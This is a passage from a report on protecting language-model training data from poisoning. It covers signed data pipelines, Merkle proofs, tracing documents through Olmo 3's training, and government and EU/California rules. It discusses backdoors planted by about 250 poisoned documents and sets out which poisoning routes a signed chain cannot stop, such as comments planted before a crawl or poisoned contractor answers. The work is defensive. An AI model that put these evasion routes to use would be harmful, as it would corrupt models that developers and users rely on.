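Suppose an archive publishes a crawl that includes the apple-tree page, and a developer filters and deduplicates the crawl before training on it. At each stage, software lists the output files with their hashes, then hashes the list to get a single value. The letters below stand for these values.

| Stage | Signer | Input | Program and settings | Output |
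|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | The archive | Live web | Not checked | A |
| Filtering | Filtering service | A | F | B |
| Deduplication | Deduplication service | B | D | C |

Before filtering, the service recomputes the hashes of the crawl files and checks the archive's signature on A. It then runs the filters, hashes the results and signs a statement that program F turned A into B. The deduplication service checks B in the same way and signs a statement for C.

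The training software has a policy that the developer wrote in advance, naming the expected crawl, the approved programs and the permitted signer for each stage. Before loading any text, it makes four checks:

1. The files on disk still hash to C.
2. All three signatures are valid and come from the permitted signers.
3. Each stage's input is the previous stage's output, starting from the expected A.
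4. F and D match the approved programs and settings.

If an intruder adds a paragraph to a stored file after filtering, the files no longer match B and deduplication doesn't start. If an employee removes a spam site from the blocklist, F changes and the last check fails. If someone substitutes last year's corpus, its signatures are valid, but it is rejected because the policy specifies this year's crawl.

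These checks depend on a complete record. F has to cover the blocklist and the quality classifier as well as the code, or someone could change them unnoticed. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) warns that dependency information in software build and testing systems is often wrong. The checks also require that the employee cannot edit the policy or obtain the filtering service's signing key, which is why the isolation at SLSA's L3 matters.

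In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) built a small version of such a check for a model that identifies vehicles by sound. Changing the labels on 48 of about 9,600 recordings made the model mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. In Dahme's design, each stage signs its output, and training stops if the dataset's hash doesn't match. This catches labels changed after signing, but not wrong labels an annotator entered beforehand.

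### Merkle trees

A hash of the full list of document hashes can show that a corpus hasn't changed, but it is an awkward way to prove that one document belongs to the corpus, because the verifier needs the whole list. For ten billion documents with 32-byte hashes, the list would be 320 gigabytes. A Merkle tree makes the proof much smaller by combining the hashes in pairs.

Take a corpus of four documents with hashes h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. The software joins each pair and hashes the result, then does the same with the two new hashes:

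h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The developer signs only the root. To prove that the third document is in the corpus, the developer supplies the document, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes the document to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the result with the signed root. A document with even one altered character would give a different root.

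Each doubling of the corpus adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Ten billion lies between two powers of two:

2³³ ≈ 8.6 billion < 10 billion < 2³⁴ ≈ 17.2 billion

The proof therefore needs 34 hashes. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so the proof is 34 × 32 = 1,088 bytes, or about 1.1 kilobytes, not counting the document itself. A proof for one of the 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's deduplicated web collection would be the same size.

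Merkle trees also reduce the computation needed for small changes. If the developer replaces one document with a blank entry after a takedown request, the software has to recompute only the hashes from that document up to the root.

Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted the method so that a developer can also prove that a document is absent, for instance in a copyright dispute. In a simple version, the software sorts the entries and shows the two neighbours that the document would have fallen between. That reveals information about the neighbours, so the researchers used a secret key to scramble the order and mixed a random number into each entry. Building the structure for 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds. At the same rate, ten billion entries would take a little under three hours, but the researchers tested no more than 100 million because the data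 had to fit in memory.

A proof of absence rules out only exact copies, so the corpus may still contain near-copies. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) instead fingerprints whole datasets with MinHash, a method for finding near-copies. Comparing fingerprints can show that two datasets are closely related without access to their contents. The method is poorly suited to detecting poisoned data because adding 250 documents to ten billion would almost never change the fingerprint.

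A signed root also doesn't prove that a developer trained the model on that corpus, a separate problem that a later section covers.

### What the checks cost

Meiklejohn and colleagues measured how long it takes to sign large files on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Hashing one terabyte took 800 seconds, or 19% of the time needed to save the file. Signing the hash added about half a second. At roughly four bytes per token, Olmo 3's main mix would be about 24 terabytes, so one such machine could hash it in five or six hours, using little compute compared with training a large model.

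Checking hashes only before training misses any later changes to the files. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) checks data as it loads into the memory of the GPUs that train the model. Training software shuffles documents, which would normally change a hash of the whole sequence. To avoid this, Sentry turns each document's hash into a row of numbers and adds the rows together, discarding any overflow. The total is the same in any order, so the software can keep a running sum for each supplier and compare it with the total that the supplier signed.

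Gan and Ghodsi tested Sentry on 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts. Authentication took 13% of the data pipeline's running time for the images and 5% for the texts, compared with 41% and 76% when it ran on a CPU. Storing a hash for every item increased the size of the image dataset by 6.5% and the text dataset by 5%. Web pages are usually longer than these texts, so hashes would probably add a smaller percentage to a web dataset.

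Nobody has published a test of Sentry on a web-sized corpus, where its design could cause two problems. The totals are complete only after the software has processed the whole dataset, by which time the model has already trained on any altered documents. If any were altered, the developer would have to discard that training or return to an earlier copy of the model. The supplier's total also covers each document once, whereas a mix like Olmo 3's drops some pages and repeats others up to seven times, so the developer would have to sign a new total for the final mix.

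*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that examines every dataset, model or software package before it enters a trusted system. The gate would check signed in-toto claims, such as those about data lineage, scan for malicious code, and then allow, quarantine or block the item. It could quarantine an unsigned dataset instead of rejecting it. The four-page paper only outlines a future evaluation, so it gives no measurements of the gate's overhead. The paper acknowledges that the gate may miss subtle backdoors.

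#### OpenSSF model signing

OpenSSF Model Signing, from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation, is the most mature of these tools. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a signed list of file hashes that can cover a model's weights, settings and datasets together. A company can sign the list through Sigstore or with its own keys.

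A signer can include a dataset in a model's bundle, but support for signing a dataset by itself was still only planned in July 2026. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, said on the foundation's podcast, *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), that this should need little new code. The software already treats a model as a directory of files, so little besides the label would have to change.

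The harder task is combining many statements about one model or dataset. Each statement currently goes in its own file, so a long pipeline could produce dozens of files. The group has considered putting the statements in one file, one per line, but Maruseac noted that somebody could delete a line. A policy that lists the required statements, like the one in the example above, would expose the deletion.

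### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so that a company can quickly find every product containing a faulty one. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have AI versions that can also list models and datasets. If every image generator had come with such a list in 2023, then after LAION-5B was withdrawn, a search could have found the generators trained on it. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that no software connected the dataset to the models made from it.

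These lists describe contents but not the process that produced them. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, adds that an inventory shouldn't count as proof that a system is safe. It may also be incomplete, since a developer can leave out an embarrassing dataset and still sign the list. Maruseac hopes to generate the lists automatically from signed records, which would at least prevent some accidental omissions.

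### Adoption by hosts

Software hosts have adopted signing quickly. According to Sigstore, the package services Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central all adopted its signed in-toto statements between May 2024 and January 2025. NVIDIA's model hub added signed models in July 2025. In OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Google describes an experiment on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets, in which the site signed each model during upload using the uploader's account. Making signing automatic probably matters a great deal, since fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used an older option that required uploaders to manage their own keys.

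The Kaggle experiment covered only models, though its write-up suggests that dataset hosts could do the same. No major host appears to sign datasets by default, but a few Hugging Face uploaders sign their own. Two examples, neither close to a web-scale corpus, are priorart's search index for software packages, which had 21 downloads in a month, and Attestrum's *wikitext-103-sealed*, a copy of a small dataset of Wikipedia articles.

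### Where web data differs from software

Open-source software usually has maintainers who control what enters the source code and can sign each release, but a gardener who publishes a web page has no such routine. The encrypted connection between the website and a crawler helps confirm which domain sent the page, but it doesn't leave a signature on the text that the crawler could show later. The signed chain therefore starts with the archive, after the gardener and any commenters have finished writing.

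Signing by website owners would offer limited protection. SLSA's Source track gives users evidence about how a change entered the source code, but the owner decides what the proper process is. If the apple-tree site accepts anonymous comments, a false comment follows the site's process, and the owner's software could sign the page automatically. A hostile publisher like the Pravda network could also sign all its articles correctly.

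Software users can also compare a build with what they expected, such as a particular version of the source code, but a developer who collects billions of pages has no expected text to compare most of them with.

Some software builds are repeatable, so an independent person can run the same build on the same source, and a different hash means that something has changed. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that this works for deterministic data preparation but not for training, where tiny differences in the order of calculations lead to different weights. They suggest checking the repeatable stages by hash and using other kinds of evidence for training.

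Some data preparation steps are repeatable only with extra care. FineWeb's deduplication keeps a random page from each group of near-copies, so a second run would match only if the developer had recorded the random choices. To save compute, an auditor could rerun page-by-page filters on a small sample of files, but deduplication is harder to sample because whether a page stays depends on the other pages.

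When nobody can repeat a step, users have to trust whoever signed its record. Cesarano and Monperrus write that SLSA and in-toto "relocate" the problem, because an attacker who controls the signing system can produce valid records for a poisoned training run. They cite the LiteLLM compromise, which also affected Mercor, as a case where a legitimate build system signed malicious output.

They also argue that both frameworks can represent only steps with a single parent, which would make them unsuitable for a corpus mixed from many sources. This seems overstated, since a program can have many dependencies, and *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that SLSA's build records include their hashes.

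### Attacks that a signed chain can and can't stop

| Attack | Result when the trainer checks the chain |
|---|---|
| An intruder or host alters a file in storage or transfer | Stopped, because the hash changes |
| Someone substitutes another corpus or an old version | Stopped if the policy names the expected one |
| An employee alters a filter without approval | Stopped if the record covers every setting and the employee can't sign for the service |
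| An intruder takes over the signing service | Not stopped, although unexpected log entries may reveal it |
| A stranger plants a comment before the crawl | Not stopped |
| A website sends the crawler false text | Not stopped |
| A contractor submits poisoned answers | Not stopped, although the record may identify the account |

For purchased data, the third row should include the instructions that contractors follow, such as those Scale AI kept in editable documents. Hashes and signatures on the finished ratings would still be valid if someone had altered the instructions. To detect the change, a vendor would have to hash the approved instructions and record that hash with each rating.

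## OLMo and the tracing of a document from web page to training step

Signatures on each stage of a pipeline identify whole files, and one file may hold millions of documents. If a developer learns that an attacker poisoned a website, the signatures don't show which documents came from it, when the model trained on them or which later models inherited the effects. The developer needs lineage records for individual documents to find out. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the data, code and training order of its Olmo models, so outsiders can try to trace a document through them, which only insiders could do for most commercial models.

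### What each document carries with it

Suppose the gardener's apple-tree page is in Olmo 3's training data. Dolma 3 stores each web document with a record of how the pipeline processed it, and the file names and training code provide the other information needed to trace the page to a training step.

| Stage | Record |
|---|---|
| Crawl | Web address, date and Common Crawl release |
| Extraction and filtering | Document ID, 128-bit hash of the text, language and quality scores |
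| Deduplication | Cluster of near-copies, if any, and the passages removed |
| Sorting | Topic and quality tier, which also name the folder |
| Tokenisation | Token file and position within it |
| Training | Seed and settings that fix the order |

The address and date let an investigator look up the original capture. According to Ai2's (2023) datasheet for the first Dolma corpus, users can recover the HTML by matching the corpus's document IDs with crawl files. This is easier with FineWeb-Edu because its rows include the path of the crawl file, as in the sample *mini fineweb edu*. Zhang and colleagues used such records to match the Nepenthes page in FineWeb to its capture. The HTML usually shows where the article ends and the comments begin, so it can reveal whether the gardener or a stranger wrote a suspicious sentence.

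Finding the training step takes some arithmetic because the software joins the documents end to end, with a marker after each, cuts the result into equal pieces called instances, and shuffles the instances in a fixed order. According to *OLMo*, Ai2 released tools that reconstruct every batch used to train the first OLMo model, along with more than 500 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved every 1,000 steps.

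The smaller Olmo 3 model has 7 billion parameters. It used instances of 8,192 tokens and trained on 512 of them at each step. If the apple-tree page starts at token 1,000,000, its instance number, counting from zero, is:

⌊1,000,000 / 8,192⌋ = 122

If the shuffle moves instance 122 to position 300,000,000, the model reads it at step:

⌊300,000,000 / 512⌋ = 585,937

With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the first to reflect the page would be at step 586,000. An average step covers about 2,700 documents, so the checkpoints just before and after the model trains on the page differ by about 2.7 million documents.

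A small change in the settings gives a different data order. MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)* describes how Google's open training software reads Ai2's token files. To guard against accidental changes, MaxText computes a hash from the sequence length, the tokeniser, and the path and length of every file. The hash doesn't cover the files' contents, so someone could replace a file with another of the same length without changing the hash.

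### Where the link breaks

When deduplication removes a copy of a text, it also removes the web address that copy came from. Ettinger and colleagues kept one arbitrary copy from each set of identical texts. If a poisoned site and a clean one carried the same article, the surviving record may contain only the clean site's address, and a search for the poisoned domain would find nothing. The investigator would have to extract the text from the archived page again and search for its hash.

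Rewriting creates text with a new hash and often no web address. For the midtraining phase, Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions and had Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrite mathematical web pages. Six such sources, in which a model reworked web pages, code or Wikipedia text, supply about 31% of the midtraining tokens. Unless the software saved the source document's ID with each new text, nobody can reliably trace a false statement to the page it came from.

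The token files are long rows of numbers, so finding a document in them requires a separate index of where each document starts and ends. OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading* warns that cutting the joined text into instances often puts the beginning of a document in one instance and the end in another, and that a model may read unrelated documents together. A trigger and the response it is meant to produce could therefore end up in different training steps. For the long-document phase, Ettinger and colleagues used a packing method that splits fewer documents.

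Developers can also merge checkpoints from separate runs. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, went through midtraining twice with the data in different orders, and its developers averaged the resulting weights. A document from that phase therefore has two positions in the training order, one for each run that contributed to the final weights.

Even the readable version of the training mix is a reconstruction. It lists every document that contributed at least one token, so it may include a page when the model was trained on only part of it.

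### How OLMoTrace finds matching text

An investigator who has a suspicious answer from a model but no suspect website can use OLMoTrace to search the training data for passages that appear word for word in the answer. Ai2 (2025) added the tool to its public chat site in April 2025. Its index covers every training stage of OLMo 2 and contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025).

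The index lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that starts there, like entries in a dictionary. The software takes the model's answer from a given word onwards and finds where it would belong in the list. The full text is rarely in the list, but one of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest possible opening with it, so a single lookup finds the longest match from each starting point. A 458-token answer contains 105,111 possible spans, but the software needs only 458 main lookups, each with about 42 comparisons, enough to search about 4.4 trillion (2⁴²) entries.

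OLMoTrace then keeps the spans with the rarest tokens, about 23 spans for an answer of that length. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer. In a test on 98 conversations, the search averaged 4.46 seconds on a machine without GPUs.

#### Why a match doesn't prove cause

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents that OLMoTrace matches to an answer as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. Many documents may contain the same phrase, and a model can assemble a common phrase from what it learned elsewhere. "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause," Hannaneh Hajishirzi of Ai2 told GeekWire. In November 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself, and OLMoTrace matched the answer to irrelevant documents.

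The true source can also be missing from the results. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens, but on pieces longer than 15 it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name breaks a long match into short ones that many files share. Reworded claims would presumably cause the same problem.

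The search starts from one of the model's answers, which is a more basic obstacle to tracing a backdoor, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger has probably never seen the answer it produces.

### Estimating a document's influence

Influence methods ask how the model would differ if it had never trained on a document. The direct test is to train it again without the document, which is far too expensive to do for each one. A standard approximation uses gradients, which describe how the model's error changes with each parameter. If g_q is the gradient for an answer q, g_z the gradient for a document z, and n the number of training documents, removing z changes the error on q by roughly:

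(1/n) · g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

A positive result means that the model would be less likely to give the answer without the document. H is a table describing how the gradients change. For a model with 7 billion parameters it would have 49 quintillion entries, so practical methods approximate it. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens. Some researchers are nonetheless trying the approach on Olmo 3, and HCAI-Lab has published influence results for its smaller model, along with samples of the training data.

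*TRAK* (2023) describes a test in which researchers fine-tune a model on short abstracts and select the facts it gets right only after fine-tuning. An influence method must then find the abstracts that state each fact. Selecting facts this way shows that the model learned them from fine-tuning, but the test still scores methods on finding abstracts that state the fact, which may not be the ones that most affected the model.

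Influence scores for single documents could also understate a coordinated attack. If 250 poisoned documents teach the same behaviour, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, because the other 249 still teach it. An investigator would need to estimate the effect of removing the whole group.

### Versioning large datasets

All of this depends on having the data exactly as it was during training. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to software, stores each version as a commit, with a hash that covers the files and the previous commit, plus the author, date and a short message. Large datasets don't fit well in Git, so tools such as DVC keep the data elsewhere and store a small file containing the data's hash in Git. lakeFS creates similar commits for collections of files in cloud storage. These tools show which files changed and who recorded the change, but they don't normally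 show which documents changed inside a large compressed file.

A dataset's Git repository may not track the data itself. In Ai2's *dolma* repository, the version files for the older Dolma corpus are lists of web addresses from which Ai2 tells users to download the data. The commit history protects only these lists. They appear to contain no hashes, since the download command treats each entry as a plain address, so a changed file at one of the addresses could go unnoticed, as with LAION's images before 2023.

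The sources of Dolma 3 are also spread across several repositories. Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* contains only the web pages and academic PDFs. It links to other datasets for code, arXiv papers, mathematics and Wikipedia, but only the Wikipedia link has a version number. Someone who follows the other links in two years may get different data unless they know which commit Ai2 used.

### A poisoned source discovered after training

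Suppose a developer has trained a model on Dolma 3 and released several versions of it, then learns that an attacker bought the apple-tree domain in June 2022 and altered its pages. Public records could support much of the search for those pages in the training data.

| Developer's question | Records to search | What the search may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Which pages came from the site? | Addresses and crawl dates after June 2022 | Copies kept under another site's address |
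| Where else does the text appear? | Text hashes and near-copy clusters | Rewritten versions |
| How often did the model read it? | Token files and the final mix | Partial documents, if the developer has only the readable mix |
| Which checkpoints include it? | Training order and step numbers | Little, if the order is exact |
| Which later models inherit it? | Model pages and dataset versions | Models whose makers don't name their base |

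The last search quickly extends to other papers and models. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the sequence from the 7-billion-parameter base model through two intermediate versions to Olmo 3 Instruct, and gives a hash for each checkpoint used. Its research team could use those hashes to tell whether they had tested an affected version. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* page links the larger Olmo 3.1 Think model to its base and three named datasets. The developer would also have to check newer models such as Olmo Hybrid, which Ai2 released in March 2026.

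Models can also pass on poisoning through the text they write. Ettinger and colleagues used OLMo 2 to write exercises that they inserted into long documents for training Olmo 3. If someone found a poisoned source in OLMo 2's training data, a list of models built from OLMo 2's weights would not include Olmo 3.

These records are reliable only if developers are honest about what they trained on. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, propose a cryptographic proof that a fine-tuned model came from a particular base model and dataset. Their method covers only training that adjusts a small set of added parameters, and producing the proof took 17 to 31 seconds per step.

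#### Repairing the model

Finding the documents doesn't repair the model. Deleting them from the corpus protects only future training runs, and a backdoor can survive a full set of later training stages on clean data, as described earlier.

Returning to a clean checkpoint, one saved before the first poisoned document, rarely saves much training, because shuffling scatters a source's documents throughout the run. If 250 poisoned documents each appeared once, at random points, the first would appear on average 1/251 of the way through. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, that is about step 5,600 of 1.4 million, so returning to the last clean checkpoint would preserve only about 0.4% of the training.

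Rolling back costs much less if the source appeared only in a late phase. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the larger Olmo 3 model cost $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. By the same method, repeating everything after the main training phase would cost about $570,000.

Lineage can still reduce the work of investigating. The poisoned documents may reveal the trigger and the response the attacker wanted, and the developer can then test every affected model for that behaviour. A test that doesn't trigger the behaviour wouldn't rule out related triggers. The developer would also have to warn people who had downloaded the weights.

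### Datasheets, Croissant and licence records

A datasheet describes a dataset through answers to standard questions. Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, with questions about why people made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and who maintains it. The 2023 datasheet for Dolma, for instance, gives the number of documents from each source and explains how to recover the raw data.

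Croissant, which the industry group MLCommons introduced in 2024, puts some of this information in a form that software can read. A Croissant file can list a dataset's licence, download addresses, file hashes and columns. A company with hundreds of datasets could search these files for a poisoned source in minutes, whereas an employee would have to read datasheets one by one. But software can read a Croissant file even when its entries are wrong.

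In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI datasets, traced more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly for fine-tuning, back to their original sources and compared the licences with those shown on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets, and the error rate was above 50%. These figures suggest that a developer should check a host's description before relying on it. The audit covered licences and attribution, so it didn't measure how many datasets contain poisoned data or have wrong hashes.

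Licence records help a company decide whether it may use a dataset, but they do little to protect against poisoning, because an attacker can release poisoned text under a valid open licence and a harmless dataset may have no licence. Source lists, version numbers, hashes and a maintainer's contact details are more useful for security because they help people find affected data and warn one another. A developer who keeps records only for lawyers may store each dataset's licence but not the document IDs needed to investigate poisoning.

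## Government guidance and law on training-data integrity

Security agencies have published detailed advice on protecting training data from poisoning, but most of the binding rules on training data serve other purposes, such as copyright, privacy and control of political content. A company can obey the disclosure rules now in force and still train on poisoned documents. An EU law names data poisoning, but it won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and it covers high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than general-purpose models as such.

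### Advice from security agencies

The May 2025 data-security sheet came from the NSA, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the sheet, which creates no penalty for ignoring it. Its ten recommendations address four problems.

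| Problem | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Where the data came from | 1. Use reliable sources and track provenance |
| Whether it has changed | 2. Check hashes in storage and transfer; 3. Sign each revision |
| Who can reach it | 4. Use trusted computing systems; 5. Classify data and control access; 6. Encrypt it; 7. Store it securely; 8. Use privacy-preserving techniques; 9. Delete it securely |
| Whether the protection is still adequate | 10. Keep reassessing the risks |

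Only the first recommendation deals directly with text falsified before the developer collected it. The NSA sheet advises organisations to use authoritative sources where possible and to log changes in a signed database that allows additions but no silent edits. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit the data.

The sheet adds separate measures for web-scale data. For lists of web addresses such as LAION's and for Wikipedia snapshots, it mostly adopts the defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed, including hashing images and copying pages in random order. It also recommends that curators periodically download the listed files again and remove or flag any that have changed.

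General web crawls are harder to protect because they have no trusted curator to catch bad edits and no original version to hash. The agencies recommend looking for consensus among websites. For example, a developer might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to control many of them.

Consensus would be difficult to apply to text. About half of the documents in RedPajama have no exact copy, so even a rule requiring one other copy would discard them. The gardener's article on apple trees might be among those, while an article that the Pravda network had posted on 150 sites would pass.

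Two other suggestions look weak against a backdoor. One is to add enough good data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples, which the agencies say works only if there are few of them. Adding good data may not help if about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor whatever the size of the corpus, or nearly so, as experiments covered later suggest. The other is to ask suppliers to certify that their data is free from known compromised material, but a supplier could honestly certify this without ever having looked for any.

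#### The eight-country guidance

The supply-chain guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre updated in March 2026 applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI, and each organisation decides which measures to prioritise. Its quarantine advice is more specific than the 2025 sheet's. New data should go onto an isolated system, where automated tests scan it for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks, and should move to internal systems only after passing. This suits vendor deliveries, but the guidance doesn't name a test that can reliably find poisoned text.

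The guidance calls using trusted sources "simple but effective" and tells organisations to require and maintain AI bills of materials. It recommends choosing models whose bills of materials list their training sources and known limitations.

The guidance also suggests training several models on different datasets, or on different parts of one dataset, and comparing their behaviour. If a developer splits a corpus in half at random, 500 poisoned documents will divide into about 250 per half, and both models may learn the same backdoor. Keeping each website's pages in the same half would make the models more likely to differ, but someone would still have to test them with the trigger to see the difference. Training a large model twice is expensive, and the guidance accepts that the method may be impractical for lower-risk uses.

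According to the guidance, joint reporting on AI data security has confirmed that hostile actors are already poisoning training data. This probably refers to the May 2025 sheet, which describes two poisoning techniques as viable threats but doesn't describe a confirmed attack on a training set.

### Screening a web-sized corpus

The 2025 sheet tells organisations to verify that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material before they ingest it. CPO Magazine's *CISA, NSA, FBI Issue New Guidelines on AI Data Security* objects that this is practical for small, single-purpose systems but not really possible at the scale large language models need.

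The agencies partly concede this. They ask for verification "as much as possible" and call the filtering of data for foundation models "a best-effort endeavor". They also advise organisations that can't check a web crawl properly not to use one until better trust infrastructure exists. Taken literally, this advice would rule out web crawls for many smaller developers.

Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than computing power, which was enough for Olmo 3's developers to run automatic filters over 252.6 billion pages. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and a reviewer needs a minute for each flagged document.

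| | Purchased set of 10,000 records | Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 250 | 250 |
| Poisoned documents caught | 225 | 225 |
| Good documents flagged | about 98 | about 31.5 million |
| Time to review the flags | about 5 hours | about 260 working years |

The developer of the larger corpus could skip the review, delete everything flagged, and lose only 1% of the documents. With a detector this good, screening the web would be practical. But the filters developers use now are far worse. Zhang and colleagues found that these filters passed poisoned documents about as often as clean ones.

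The objection is therefore right about current methods, though the number of documents is only part of the reason. People can make up for a poor detector by reading all of a small dataset, but nobody can read an entire web crawl. Even in a small dataset, a reader may not recognise a subtle falsehood or a trait hidden in lists of numbers.

### Which rules are binding

The table compares the main rules as they stood in late 2026. It includes the UK code because a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract.

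| Rule | Main demand | Who checks | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Data quality, records of origin and defences against poisoning | The provider, sometimes an approved assessor, and public authorities | Orders to correct the system; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU training summary, enforceable since August 2026 | Disclosure | The EU's AI Office | Fines of up to the same amounts |
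| California's AB 2013, since January 2026 | Disclosure | No assigned agency; the state's attorney general can sue | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| China's rules for public generative AI services, since 2023 | Lawful sourcing and screening for banned content | The provider, then the internet regulator | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |
| US defence act for 2026 | Security of military AI, including against poisoning | The Defense Department | Depends on the contract |
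| UK code of practice, 2025 | Security and records of sources | Nobody, unless a customer asks | No legal penalty |

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its use, for example in hiring, education or medical devices. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires providers of such systems to have data management practices that cover collection, labeling, cleaning and "the origin of data". The datasets must be representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. A provider could satisfy much of this with the datasheets and lineage records described earlier.

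A different provision covers poisoning. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Providers must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which sets duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 15's poisoning provision is open to interpretation. A contractor who submits poisoned answers may not be an unauthorised third party, and a site owner who publishes false text on their own pages hasn't broken into any system. The provision's reference to attacks that manipulate the training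 data could still cover both cases, but neither article gives a test or threshold for deciding.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight as reasons. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

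Under the Omnibus, authorities will also treat a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. One condition is that the manufacturer demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires, so this shouldn't remove the duty to consider poisoning.

A hospital software company that builds on another developer's model can't inspect the web pages in that model's corpus. Under the amended act, the company and its supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. The requirement exempts free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models. The agreement could require a model's developer to disclose whether a named dataset was in its corpus, though the act doesn't list this disclosure.

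The AI Office can enter premises, copy records and question staff when the same company makes both an AI system and its underlying general-purpose model. It can also order a company to keep data, which would matter in a poisoning investigation because a developer might otherwise delete its older crawls.

### The EU's public training summary

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that put new general-purpose models on the EU market to publish a summary of the training content. The act's stated aims are transparency and helping copyright holders and others to exercise their rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a standard form, which the Commission describes as a minimum. Slaughter and May, a law firm, notes that the summary must appear on the company's website and wherever else it distributes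 the model. The summary can give less detail about licensed data.

For crawled text, the form requires a list of the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small companies. If a developer crawled ten million domains, the list would leave out nine million. It would probably omit the gardener's small site and a lapsed domain that an attacker had bought to publish 250 documents. The form doesn't require hashes, crawl dates for each page or the results of poisoning tests.

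The AI Office could not compel anyone to comply during the first year. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Office gained formal powers on 2 August 2026, and that models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The Office can now demand the summary and other documents, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that incomplete or misleading replies can lead to fines.

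When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 published summaries and estimated that another 20 models should have had one. The estimate of 20 is preliminary and comes from an outside group, not the AI Office.

### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary covers the data's sources, the approximate number of data points, collection dates, any cleaning, any use of synthetic data, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal information. Developers don't have to show that the data is unaltered or lawfully obtained.

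*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the bill became weaker. An early version would have required "a description" of the data. After companies objected that the bill was vague and threatened trade secrets, legislators required only a summary, allowed general ranges for dataset sizes and added exemptions.

In the first filings, OpenAI posted a short document that named broad categories, such as public data, data from partners and synthetic data. Google posted a similarly brief statement for all its generative AI services and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material. Anthropic's filing was the most detailed and tried to cover every required item. Shen and colleagues considered none of the three specific enough to act on.

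xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to block the law in late 2025. It argued that the law forces companies to reveal trade secrets, in breach of the Fifth Amendment, and compels speech, in breach of the First. It also argued that competitors would benefit from the disclosures more than consumers would.

### China's sampling rules

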